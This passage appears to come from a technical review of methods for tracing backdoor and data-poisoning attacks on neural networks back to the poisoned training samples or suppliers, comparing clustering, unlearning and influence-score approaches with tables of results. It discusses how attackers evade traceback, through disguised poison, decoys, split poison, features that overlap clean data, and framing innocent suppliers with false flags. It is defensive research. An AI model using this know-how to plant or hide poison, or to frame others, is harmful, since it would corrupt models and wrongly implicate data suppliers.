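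The times come from a machine with one Nvidia Titan X graphics card and 12 Intel Xeon processors. On VGGFace, which has 2.6 million training images, clustering took 83% of the computation. Spreading the work over five machines cut the total from about 209 minutes to 50.

The 1,000 misclassifications for each dirty-label attack are not 1,000 independent tests. The team built ten versions of each of these attacks, with ten different target classes, and took 100 misclassifications from each version. The first split doesn't depend on the misclassified input at all, and later splits depend on it only through the decisions about which clusters to clear. Many of the 100 inputs probably led to exactly the same list of accused samples. This may partly explain why the standard deviations for precision and recall never exceed 0.2 percentage points. (It is unclear how the clean-label attacks fit this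 design. Each set of triggerless poison normally produces just one misclassification, and the malware backdoor had only one target class, benign software.)

The method has worked less well for other researchers in settings it wasn't designed for. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) adapted it to look for malicious participants in federated learning. They gave it access to every participant's data and labeled as malicious anyone with an above-average share of flagged samples.

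In 13 of 15 tests, this found every malicious participant. But it also accused innocent participants in 13 of the 15 tests, and in the worst case it accused 37.5% of them. The accusation rule, which Jia and colleagues added, probably causes some of these errors, because a participant can be slightly above average by chance. They also found that the original method does worse when the training data is unbalanced.

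*Beware What You Autocomplete* uses Poison Forensics as a baseline for code-completion models and argues that clustering works poorly there because attackers write the poisoned code to look harmless.

### Attackers who know about the method

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who know exactly how the traceback works and adapt their poison to evade it. These attackers could read all the training data and change each input value by up to 10%. The paper gives the number of these countermeasures as four, five or six in different places. The table shows the strongest settings reported in detail at which the attack still worked, along with results for unmodified attacks.

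| Attack | What the attacker tried | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan, VGGFace | Nothing | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Trojan, VGGFace | Making poison resemble clean data | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Trojan, VGGFace | Adding 10,000 decoy samples | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Trojan, VGGFace | Splitting the poison into two groups | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 86.1% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
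| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | Making poison resemble clean data | 8.7% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | Adding 10 decoy samples | 13.1% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

Disguises and decoys made the attack fail long before they hid the poison. Splitting the poison into two groups had almost no downside for the attacker, but the groups stayed fairly close together, and the method still found nearly all of the poison. Shan and colleagues think that samples with the same trigger and purpose naturally stay together. Putting two different triggers in one input did not help the attacker either, as precision and recall stayed above 98.4%. When the attacker poisoned up to half of the training data, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92% across all the countermeasures. The method also worked against TaCT, an attack that hides the difference between clean and poisoned features.

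These results are strong, though slightly weaker than the paper's overview suggests. The overview reports a maximum drop of less than 4% in precision or recall, but the decoys lowered precision on the Trojan attack by 5.7 percentage points.

A bigger limitation is that the countermeasures with detailed results all target the clustering, not the unlearning test. *UTrace* identifies that test as a weak point because approximate and exact unlearning differ so much. *UTrace* also tests a simpler method that unlearns one supplier's data at a time. Against an attack on a small group of similar images, this method found 40% of the malicious suppliers when two of 20 were malicious, and none when eight were. In the BadNets tests, it found all of the malicious suppliers.

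Poison Forensics should be less vulnerable to this tactic because it groups samples by gradient rather than by supplier. Identical poisoned samples have identical gradients, so they normally end up in the same cluster.

### Errors without poisoning

Unlike PIFC-CLD, Poison Forensics may return no suspects. If unlearning either cluster raises the loss in the first round, the method can clear neither, so it concludes that poisoning did not cause the error and stops. In later rounds, the same result means only poison is left.

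This rule makes the first split especially important. If the split divides the poison between the two clusters, the investigator may wrongly conclude that there was no attack. If there was no attack but one cluster happens to be cleared, the search continues and may end by identifying clean samples as poisoned.

Shan and colleagues reason that natural mistakes and adversarial test inputs both depend on fine details of the trained model, so unlearning any large part of the data should disturb the error. That explains why the loss would change, but not why it would always rise. If a model misclassifies a cat as a dog, for example, unlearning a cluster that contains most of the cats could easily make it more confident in "dog", and the method would then judge that cluster benign and continue.

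The rule did better in practice than this argument suggests. Poison Forensics tested four ways of perturbing inputs to fool a model, with 100 inputs for each on each of the five datasets, plus 100 ordinary errors per dataset. The method correctly attributed none of these 2,500 errors to poisoning.

Part of that test is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The face-recognition model was 99.9% accurate, so it would have needed about 100,000 test photographs to make 100 ordinary errors, but its dataset had only 762 training photographs. The paper also doesn't specify whether the tested models contained poison unrelated to the errors, which would be a harder case.

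Even if every figure is right, finding no false alarms in 500 ordinary errors is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, an owner who investigated 10,000 ordinary errors would accuse innocent suppliers in about 60 of them.

### Framing an innocent supplier

An attacker could also cause a false alarm on purpose, without poisoning anything, by using a "false flag" input to frame an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues expect this to be harder than fooling the model alone, because the attacker must also steer the traceback, which requires access to the training data. They did not test it.

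The unlearning test offers only limited protection. It identifies samples that the error depends on, and an attacker might craft an error that does depend on the innocent supplier's samples. The test would then correctly identify the cause of the error, even though the supplier of those samples was not to blame. A distance rule seems easier to exploit, since the attacker only needs an input whose features are close to those of the chosen supplier's images.

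Later work on traceback has mostly set the problem aside. *Beware What You Autocomplete* assumes that users report errors honestly and explicitly excludes false flags. *UTrace* makes the same assumption but acknowledges that a malicious user could report errors to incriminate a data owner, and suggests cryptographic commitments as a possible defence. Commitments could help to prove that the model received the reported input and gave the reported answer, but not that the person who submitted the input did so in good faith.

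*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang and Deng, 2024) gives evidence that people with something to gain can manipulate a related kind of tool. It studies systems that pay data suppliers according to how much their samples influence a model. One attack increased a supplier's payment by at least 200%, and another by 185% to 643%. In both, the supplier inflates the measured influence of their own data. Framing someone requires inflating the influence of another person's data, which may be harder, but the investigator would rely on a similar measurement.

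### Cost compared with a distance rule

Poison Forensics is far more demanding than PIFC-CLD, which makes a single pass over one class. It needs the complete training set and the model's parameters, and each round can require two fine-tuning runs over all the data. For Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, 10.7 rounds could require about 21 such runs to explain one error.

The owner also needs a record of how the model was originally trained. In the documentation for the code, listed on Ecosyste.ms as *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks*, the developers advise using the same learning rate, optimiser and data augmentation for unlearning as for the original training, but lowering the learning rate if the process becomes unstable. The code covers only BadNets on CIFAR-10, so anyone checking the other eight combinations has to adapt it first.

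This work lets the owner learn whether the error depends on the suspected samples. A distance rule shows only that the model represents them similarly to the misclassified input.

An owner who lacks the resources to run the full procedure could use PIFC-CLD to choose a cluster and then unlearn only that cluster. If the model still made the same error with the same confidence, the owner would have good reason to doubt the accusation. Neither paper reports a test of this combination.

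## When poisoned and clean features overlap

A nearest-cluster rule such as PIFC-CLD's finds the poison only if the poisoned samples separate from the clean ones in feature space and the misclassified input lies nearer to the poison. Simple backdoors seem to meet both conditions, but some later attacks break one or both, and some models divide a class in ways unrelated to poison.

### Where simple backdoors put their poison

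Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, plotted the features of CIFAR-10 images under five backdoor attacks, three dirty-label and two clean-label. In all five plots, the poisoned images form their own cluster. In the dirty-label attacks, this cluster contains ten smaller ones, one for each class the images came from, so the features still depend on what each picture shows. In the clean-label attacks, the poisoned images all come from the target class and form a single dense cluster.

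The plots are good evidence of separation, but they don't show where a misclassified input would land. Yue and colleagues first describe the features as coming from "the test result" but later explain that the plots use only training data. In a dirty-label attack, a triggered test photo of a cat should land near the triggered training cats, because the attacker made them all the same way. That reasoning is weaker for clean-label attacks, where the poison consists of dogs with triggers but the misclassified input might be a cat with a trigger, which resembles nothing in the plot.

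The plots also show attacks that used a lot of poison. The dirty-label attacks poisoned 10% of the training set, so about half of the images labelled "dog" were poisoned. The team drew the plots with t-SNE, which reduces features to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points together. It doesn't preserve distances, so a wide gap in the plot may be narrower in the full feature space, where k-means normally runs.

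There is some indirect evidence about test inputs. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, poisoned traffic-sign classifiers and then put the trigger on random pictures that belonged to none of the classes. The models assigned at least 98.7% of these pictures to the target class. In this kind of backdoor, the trigger seems to outweigh everything else in the image, so a triggered test image should have similar features to the triggered training images. (Strictly, a shared prediction shows only that the images are on the same side of the decision boundary, not that they are close together.)

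*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) argues that training draws every sample labelled as the target class, including the dirty-label poison, towards the average features of that class, and that triggered inputs follow. Its CIFAR-10 plots, with 1% poison, show triggered images moving in that direction. This is a reason to expect the misclassified input to lie near the poison, but it also casts doubt on whether the poison separates from the clean samples. If the process went all the way, the input would be about as close to the clean centroid as to the poisoned one, and the nearest-cluster rule would do little better than chance.

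### Measuring the gap

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence ten backdoor attacks leave in the images, the features and the network's weights. One of their feature measures is the silhouette score, which Chen and colleagues used to judge how well k-means had split a class. Tajalli's team instead used it to measure how far the truly poisoned samples separate from the clean ones, and found that it can be misleading when the poison is rare or comes from several source classes.

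An invented example shows the problem with several source classes. Suppose a class has 80 clean samples around (0, 0), ten poisoned cats around (5, 0) and ten poisoned trucks around (−5, 0). Both groups of poison are well away from the clean samples, but their combined average is (0, 0), the same as the clean average. A poisoned cat is also farther, on average, from the other poisoned samples than from the clean ones. Its silhouette is therefore negative, which wrongly suggests that it belongs with the clean samples.

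A nearest-cluster rule would also make errors on such a class. The best two-way split puts one poisoned group in its own cluster and leaves the other with the clean samples. Suppose the ten poisoned cats have their own cluster. If the misclassified input is a triggered cat, the rule flags those ten cats, with 100% precision and 50% recall. If the input is a triggered truck, the rule flags the other cluster, which has 80 clean samples and ten poisoned trucks. Recall is still 50%, but precision falls to 11%.

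Tajalli and colleagues deal with this by comparing each source class with the clean samples separately. They adapt the Davies–Bouldin index, an older measure of cluster overlap. Let $B_t$ be the clean samples of the target class $t$, and $P_p$ the poisoned samples that originally came from class $p$. Then

$$\text{DBI}_{t,p} = \frac{S(B_t) + S(P_p)}{M(B_t, P_p)}, \qquad S(A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{z \in A} \|z - \mu_A\|_2, \qquad M(B_t, P_p) = \|\mu_{B_t} - \mu_{P_p}\|_2 .$$

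$S$ is the average distance of a group's samples from its centroid, and $M$ is the distance between the two centroids. The class-specific Davies–Bouldin index, or CDBI, is the average over all source classes $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\text{CDBI} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \text{DBI}_{t,p} .$$

A higher CDBI means more overlap. If each group in the invented example has an average spread of 1, both comparisons give (1 + 1)/5, so the CDBI is 0.4 and correctly indicates that the poison is separate.

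The table gives some of the team's results for a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Training data poisoned | Attack success | Silhouette (higher = more separate) | CDBI (higher = more overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 100% | 0.507 | 0.574 |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 0.355 | 0.627 |
| BppAttack | 5% | 99.8% | 0.500 | 0.640 |
| WaNet | 5% | 98.5% | 0.382 | 0.641 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 87.9% | 0.149 | 5.19 |
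| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 0.050 | 3.42 |
| Narcissus | 0.3% | 98.9% | −0.007 | 5.92 |

WaNet and BppAttack have almost the same CDBI, but WaNet's silhouette is much lower because its poison had split into groups by source class. Those groups were no closer to the clean samples, so the lower silhouette doesn't mean that WaNet's poison is better hidden. With BadNets, the silhouette dropped by almost a third when the poison fell from 5% to 0.3% of the data, while the CDBI barely changed. A silhouette score normally averages over all samples, so when poison is rare, the score mostly reflects how spread out the clean samples are.

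The two measures usually agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 across all the experiments. But both have a weakness, because the team computed them on two-dimensional t-SNE maps. When the team recomputed the CDBI from the full features on CIFAR-10, the ranking of attacks had a correlation of only 0.52 with the t-SNE rankings. The table is therefore a better guide to large differences between attacks than to how k-means would handle any one attack.

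The type of network also matters. BadNets succeeded every time on both ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, but its silhouette score was 0.507 on ResNet-18 and 0.263 on the transformer. A traceback method that works on one kind of network may therefore do worse on another, even against the same attack.

### Hidden from people, hidden in the features

A trigger that people can't see may still leave an obvious gap between the features of poisoned and clean images. BppAttack changes pixel values by only about 2%, yet its poisoned images separated from the clean ones almost as well as those of BadNets, which uses a visible patch. Across all the experiments, Tajalli and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much an attack changes the image and how far its poisoned images separate from clean ones in the features.

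Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and Narcissus are harder to trace because their poison overlaps heavily with the clean samples. For Adap-Patch, the result does not depend on one lucky training run. Over 15 runs, its CDBI ranged from 1.42 to 10.76, while the highest value among 28 models attacked with simpler methods was 0.73. (The simpler attacks used more poison, but BadNets suggests that this makes little difference to the CDBI.)

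In these attacks the separation assumption fails, so both clusters contain a mix of poisoned and clean images. Suppose a class of 5,000 images contains 250 poisoned ones, and k-means divides it into groups of 3,000 and 2,000, each 5% poisoned. If the rule selects the smaller group, it flags 1,900 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, for a precision of 5% and a recall of 40%. Selecting the larger group raises recall to 60% but leaves precision at 5%.

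Choosing the nearer cluster may also fail, because Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend and Narcissus all use a stronger trigger at test time than in training. The team used silhouette scores to describe the poisoned training images and another measure to compare clean images with triggered test images. On that second measure, Adap-Patch and Narcissus scored 1.91 and 1.90 at 0.3% poison, close to the 2.01 for BadNets at 5%. So in these two attacks, the triggered test images stood out about as clearly as in BadNets, even though the poisoned training images blended in with the clean ones. The misclassified input could then be far from both clusters, and the slightly nearer one might not contain more of the poison.

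Hiding the poison often makes an attack less reliable, as Shan and colleagues also found when they disguised poison as clean data. The attack that left the least evidence in the features, Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet, succeeded only 41.6% of the time.

Triggerless poison can overlap with clean samples simply because some of it never gets where the attacker wants it in feature space. Shan and colleagues suspect that these poisoned images are hard to find because they contribute little to the misclassification. Their recall rose from 94.9% to 99.4% as they let the attacker change each image more, which supports this explanation. A nearest-cluster rule would probably miss the same images, because they still lie among the clean samples. Abomakhleb and colleagues may have seen few of them, since they set unusually loose limits on how much an attack could change each image.

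### Source-specific backdoors

In a source-specific backdoor, the trigger works only on images from certain classes. For example, it might make a face-recognition system mistake one administrator for the chief executive, but have no effect on anyone else. Tang and colleagues call their version TaCT, for "targeted contamination attack". In one traffic-sign test, the model misclassified 97% of triggered images from the source class, but only 12.1% of those from other classes.

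The trigger no longer determines the prediction by itself, so the features have to reflect the content of the image too. In a plot of the target class along its two main directions of variation, the poisoned images were mixed in with the clean ones. Activation Clustering's silhouette scores did not clearly distinguish the poisoned class from the others, and Neural Cleanse identified the target class in only 89 of 1,376 models. As with Adap-Patch, a nearest-cluster rule would flag whichever mixture of poisoned and clean images happened to be nearer.

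Poison Forensics did much better. Shan and colleagues confirmed that TaCT's poison was inseparable from clean data in the network's activations, but they could still separate the two using gradients. TaCT lowered the method's precision and recall by less than four percentage points. (They describe this result as covering four backdoor tasks in one place and five backdoor attacks in another.) They believe gradients work better because gradients measure how each sample affects the model.

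That explanation is probably incomplete. Poison Forensics uses gradients from the final layer, and within the target class, a sample's features determine that gradient. Two samples with identical features would therefore have identical gradients, although a small difference in features can become a larger one in the gradients. So the poison's features must have differed at least slightly from those of the clean samples. A two-dimensional plot could easily hide this difference, since points that overlap in two dimensions may be far apart in a third. Poison Forensics also splits the data repeatedly, so it doesn't need to isolate the poison on the first attempt.

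Tang and colleagues propose a different solution, which is to learn from the other classes what ordinary variation looks like. Their method, SCAn, treats the features of a sample in class $t$ as

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\mu_t$ is common to the whole class and $\varepsilon$ covers variation such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that $\varepsilon$ follows the same distribution in every class. If a class contains poison, its samples should have two different values of $\mu$ but the same kind of variation around each. SCAn tests whether two values fit the class much better than one.

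Suppose lighting shifts the features of all traffic signs by about 10 units in one direction, while the trigger shifts them by 5 units in another direction, where signs normally vary by only 1 unit. K-means treats all directions equally, so it would probably divide the class into bright and dark signs. SCAn can estimate from the other classes how much features normally vary in each direction, so the trigger's 5-unit shift stands out despite the larger differences in lighting.

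SCAn needs a small set of clean data. It assumes that examples vary in the same way within every class, which suits faces and road signs better than classes that each vary differently. Tang and colleagues designed it for screening, but an investigator could replace the k-means clusters with SCAn's two groups and check which group fits the misclassified input better.

### Classes that split in other ways

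In speech models, clustering can split a class by something other than whether its examples are poisoned, even when the attacker makes no effort to hide the poison. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that transcribes speech and predicts the speaker's gender, age and emotion. The team planted a simple dirty-label backdoor in each of the four tasks in turn, using a short sound as the trigger. The attacks succeeded between 93.7% and 99.2% of the time with the team's main audio encoder, the part of the model that turns sound into features.

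The team then applied Activation Clustering to the encoder's features. Two-way clustering failed to isolate the poison in any of the four tasks, and mostly separated men from women. The encoder has to support all four tasks, so gender can have a larger effect on the features than a backdoor in one of them. The gender task was the only one where the clusters didn't follow gender. Splitting the class by gender would have found the poison there, because it consisted of male voices labelled "female".

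When a class splits into clusters by gender, a nearest-cluster rule is likely to flag recordings of people whose voices resemble the speaker's. In the age task, one cluster was 98% male, and 35% of its recordings were poisoned. If a misclassified recording of a man was closest to this cluster, about two-thirds of the flagged recordings would be clean. An honest supplier that specialised in male voices could then take much of the blame.

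Using four clusters instead of two put the poisoned recordings in a single cluster in all four tasks. However, Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error, which an investigator can't do without already knowing which recordings are poisoned. The other clusters formed around features unrelated to the attack. In the emotion task, for example, 84% of the recordings in one cluster were of people saying "It's eleven o'clock".

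Extra clusters also make it harder to choose the right one. Fortier and colleagues point out that comparing sizes or silhouettes becomes unreliable as the number of clusters grows. The investigator can instead choose whichever of the four centroids is nearest to the misclassified recording. But if the speaker in that recording said "It's eleven o'clock", the nearest cluster might be the one for that sentence. Unlearning that cluster should reveal the mistake.

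### Training the network to separate the poison

If the network's features don't separate the poison, the owner can try to train a network whose features do. Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024), in *LFPD*, add a term to the training loss that draws together the features of images with matching local patterns:

$$\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\, \|\phi(x_i) - \phi(x_j)\|_2 .$$

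The first sum is the ordinary loss of the model $f$. In the second, $s_{ij}$ measures how well images $i$ and $j$ match, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the match affects training. To calculate $s_{ij}$, the method finds ten corners in each image and counts how many have a close match in the other. It ignores pairs of images that match no better than verified clean images from different classes. Images that share a trigger should match unusually well, so training draws their features together and away from the other samples of the target class.

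After training, LFPD fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of the verified clean images in each class and flags training images that fall too far from it. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poison, or 150 images, it caught all of the poison from TaCT, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, while wrongly flagging 0.3%, 0% and 0.2% of the clean images, respectively. CCA-UD, which worked well on simpler backdoors, caught none of the poison from these attacks. After the owner unlearned the images LFPD flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 6.3% of the time and the model remained at least 91.3% accurate.

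These results are impressive, but even a false-positive rate of 0.3% matters when poison is so rare. For TaCT, it means flagging about 150 clean images along with the 150 poisoned ones, a precision of about 50%. An investigator who knew the predicted class could keep only the flagged images in that class. If the false positives were spread evenly over the ten classes, only about 15 would remain, and precision would rise to about 91%. The cut-off was also unusually favourable, because the team chose it using the true list of poisoned images, which an investigator would not have. The comparison with the five rival methods was still fair, because the team chose their cut-offs the same way.

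LFPD also replaces one assumption with another, because it needs the poisoned images to share patterns that its corner matching can detect. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that some assumption is unavoidable, because finding backdoored samples without assuming anything about the data or the attack is an ill-defined problem. It adds that an attacker who knows a defence relies on separable features can design an attack to defeat it. An attacker who knows what LFPD relies on could possibly do the same. For example, a trigger that gradually changed the brightness of the whole image might leave too few patterns to match.

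Traceback poses a further problem because LFPD requires control of training, while the investigator starts with a model that has already made the error. The investigator would have to train a new network with the extra term and check that it misclassifies the same input. If the new network doesn't, its clusters may still reveal poisoned images, but they are weaker evidence that those images caused the original mistake.

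## Influence scores and similarity rankings of single samples

The main alternative to clustering is to score each training sample for its effect on the misclassification, then rank the samples by score. Unlike a cluster, a ranking gives the investigator an order in which to inspect samples. But it has no natural cutoff, so the investigator has to decide how many of the top-ranked samples to treat as poisoned.

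Influence scores estimate how the model would have behaved if a sample had counted for more or less in training. Similarity rankings only compare each sample's features with those of the misclassified input. They take much less computation, but they assume, as PIFC-CLD does, that the samples closest to the misclassified input caused the error.

### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure a sample's contribution would be to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every image in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect from the finished model. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training sample $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss on the misclassified input, scored against the wrong label $c$. The sample's influence is

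$$I_i = g_t^{\top} H^{-1} g_i ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Giving sample $i$ slightly more weight in training moves the model's parameters in the direction $-H^{-1} g_i$. If $I_i$ is positive, that move makes the model more confident in the wrong label, so the sample supports the error.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, it has about 125 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. EK-FAC, a common approximation, handles each layer separately.

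When Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69%. They got no result on ImageNet because the computation timed out after 15 days on four graphics cards. Their own method, which clusters gradients, took less than two and a half hours on ImageNet with one card.

They attribute the poor accuracy to the group effect that led them to test whole clusters. A single poisoned image has so little effect that errors in the approximation can easily hide it. Adding up the scores of single samples doesn't fully solve this because, as Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) note in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, the sum ignores interactions between samples and can count near-duplicates several times.

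### When the model has learned the poison too well

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses renormalisation to correct a weakness common to all gradient-based influence scores. The scores depend on the length of each sample's gradient, which is very short for samples that the model already classifies confidently. Suppose two images have the same features and label, but the model gives that label a probability of 90% for one and 99.9% for the other. In the final layer, the first image's gradient is about 100 times as long, so its score is about 100 times as high. Images with a conspicuous trigger are easy to learn, so an effective backdoor could give them low scores.

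Their score, GAS, builds on a simpler one called TracIn, which leaves out the Hessian. TracIn multiplies the two gradients together at several checkpoints saved during training, weights each product by the learning rate $\eta_r$ at checkpoint $r$, and adds them up. GAS does the same after dividing each gradient by its length:

$$\text{TracIn}_i = \sum_r \eta_r \; g_t^{(r)} \cdot g_i^{(r)}, \qquad \text{GAS}_i = \sum_r \eta_r \; \frac{g_t^{(r)} \cdot g_i^{(r)}}{\|g_t^{(r)}\| \, \|g_i^{(r)}\|} .$$

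If the score ignores gradient length, a well-learned sample can score as highly as a badly learned one whose gradient points in the same direction. Poison Forensics instead avoids short gradients by computing each gradient against a label that gives every class equal probability.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also use GAS in a framework called FIT, which identifies the inputs an attacker targeted. FIT could help an investigator who isn't yet sure that an error came from poisoning. They tested both methods on images, text and speech, including against an attacker who tried to evade them.

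### Comparing the input with altered copies

A clean sample can score highly because it affects the model's predictions in general. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, try to exclude such samples by checking whose influence disappears when the misclassified input changes. They make several altered copies of the input, each with a random new label and a distortion such as a blur, a rotation or a change of colour. For each training sample $i$ and altered copy $j$, they compute

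$$\Delta I_{ij} = I_i(\text{altered copy } j) - I_i(\text{original input}) .$$

The method flags a sample if its influence drops by more than a set amount for all but a few of the copies. Li and colleagues found that the influence of poisoned samples dropped consistently, while that of clean samples mostly changed little or in no consistent direction. (The influence formula in their paper has the opposite sign from the one above. With that sign, the poison's scores should rise instead, so the results presumably use the sign given here.)

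The new label probably has such a large effect because the model was confident in the old one. If the model gives the wrong label $c$ a probability of 99%, the misclassified input has a very small gradient for $c$. Its gradient for a random label is more than 100 times as large in the final layer. Samples that trained the model to predict $c$ now count heavily against the new label. Clean samples of class $c$ can also count against it, and changing only the label gave a precision of 4.0% for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Changing only the image raised precision to 14.4%, but recall was 68.9%, compared with 97.5% for the label alone. Changing both gave a precision of 17.6% and a recall of 99.1%.

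The table compares the full method with plain EK-FAC influence scores. The frequency trigger is a faint pattern spread across the whole image, and as in BadNets, the attacker also changes the label.

| Attack and dataset | Training data poisoned | EK-FAC: precision / recall | Δ-Influence: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 2.8% / 67.1% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 2.9% / 100% | 13.3% / 100% |
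| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.8% / 17.4% | 3.3% / 19.4% |
| BadNets, CIFAR-100 | 0.7% | 3.2% / 70.0% | 37.3% / 96.9% |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-100 | 0.25% | 0.9% / 96.8% | 2.9% / 100% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 0.25% | 0.4% / 47.2% | 2.1% / 62.4% |

Δ-Influence did better than EK-FAC in every test, but its precision is far too low to justify accusing anyone. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 2,300 clean images along with 496 poisoned ones. Li and colleagues mainly want to repair the model, and the method worked for that. After they retrained without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six tests, compared with only three for the best rival methods.

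In the Witches' Brew experiments on CIFAR-10, removing about 97 of the 500 poisoned images stopped the attack completely. When the team instead removed the other 403, the attack still worked every time. They conclude that the method had found the few images that mattered. That may be right, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the first removal also took out roughly 2,800 clean images that the method had flagged by mistake, and the second took out none. Removing only the 97 poisoned images would have been a better test.

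More misclassified inputs can help trace a backdoor attack. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, precision against BadNets rose from 49.0% with one triggered image to 66.7% with five, but only to 67.2% with ten. In a triggerless attack, the investigator normally has only one misclassified input.

Li and colleagues also tried starting from a known poisoned training image. On CIFAR-10, this found only 8.4% of the Witches' Brew poison, and removing the flagged images didn't stop the attack. On CIFAR-100, it found 84.0%, compared with 62.4% when they started from the misclassified input, and removing the images flagged from either starting point stopped the attack. The misclassified input was the more reliable starting point, although using it didn't always find more of the poison.

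### Why large classes look guilty

Each training sample labelled "ship" makes the model slightly more likely to predict "ship". If the training set has many such samples, their combined effect can be large, and the clean ones may look as responsible as the poisoned ones when the model misclassifies an input as "ship".

Jia and colleagues tested this on 20,431 CIFAR-10 images, with some classes much larger than others. They added a trigger to 10% of the images and chose one of the larger classes as the target. Poison Forensics found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. Jia and colleagues added a clustering step to GAS to decide which images to flag based on its scores. This version also found all the poisoned images and flagged 19.1% of the clean ones. Because clean images outnumbered poisoned ones nine to one, both results imply a precision of about 37%. On the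 balanced version of CIFAR-10, Poison Forensics had reached 99.5% precision against BadNets.

Both methods wrongly flagged about 3,500 images as poisoned. Most of these could be clean images from one large class, since a full CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images. If so, searching only the predicted class would not have helped, because those images were already in it.

Jia and colleagues had met the same problem in federated learning. A client that holds many images of the target class sends updates that push the model towards that class, so it can look as guilty as an attacker. Their own method, FLForensics, gives each client two influence scores. During training, the server regularly saves the shared model and the update $v_i^{(r)}$ that client $i$ sends in round $r$. After an error, it computes

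$$s_i = -\sum_r \alpha_r \, \nabla \ell\big(F_r(x_t),\, c\big)^{\top} v_i^{(r)} ,$$

where $F_r$ is the shared model in round $r$, $\alpha_r$ is the learning rate, and $x_t$ and $c$ are the misclassified input and its wrong label. A high score means that the client's updates moved the model towards the error. The server then calculates a second score, $s'_i$, in the same way but with an unrelated input in place of $x_t$. This can be an image of random noise, as long as the server scores it against the same label.

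A client with many clean ships should score highly on both inputs, because its updates push the model towards "ship" for any image. A malicious client should have a high $s_i$ but a low $s'_i$, because its updates push the model towards "ship" mainly for the inputs it is attacking. The other clients should have low scores on both.

FLForensics puts the two scores on similar scales and groups the clients with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It treats clusters with a positive average $s_i$ as suspect. For each suspect cluster, it divides the average $s'_i$ by the average $s_i$, and it flags the cluster as malicious if the result is no higher than the same ratio for all the suspect clusters combined. It checks the ratio individually for any client that HDBSCAN leaves unclustered.

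Suppose that 20 malicious clients have scores of about $(8, 1)$, ten honest clients with many ships have scores of about $(6, 7)$, and 70 others have negative scores. The 30 suspects have a combined ratio of

$$\frac{20 \times 1 + 10 \times 7}{20 \times 8 + 10 \times 6} = \frac{90}{220} \approx 0.41 .$$

The malicious cluster has a ratio of about 0.13 and the ship-heavy one about 1.17, so the method accuses only the malicious clients.

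The combined ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one suspect cluster's ratio is always at or below it. FLForensics, like PIFC-CLD, can therefore accuse someone even when no attack caused the error. Jia and colleagues suggest a separate check. If every suspect cluster has a ratio between 0.2 and 5, they conclude that the error did not come from the attack. The check was right for 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 other misclassified inputs.

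Across 15 combinations of attack and dataset, FLForensics flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients as malicious and missed at most 12.5% of malicious ones. With only the first score, it flagged 11% to 13% of honest clients on CIFAR-10. The second score made an even bigger difference on the unbalanced images, where Jia and colleagues treated each training image as a client. There, FLForensics flagged 0.8% of the clean images and missed 0.5% of the poisoned ones, which implies a precision of about 93%. Replacing random noise with a real image of the target class raised precision to about 98%.

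That is good evidence that a comparison input can correct for class size, although it comes from one dataset and one attack. FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, needs records that many owners won't have kept. For CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, these records took up about 15 gigabytes.

### Ranking by features alone

The simplest ranking uses no gradients and sorts the training samples by how similar their features are to those of the misclassified input. This can work very well against a plain backdoor. Tailor and colleagues poisoned 50 images in each CIFAR-10 class by adding a small black-and-white pattern unique to that class and relabelling the images as the next class. For each misclassified input, they counted how many of the 50 images with the same trigger appeared in the top 50 of each ranking.

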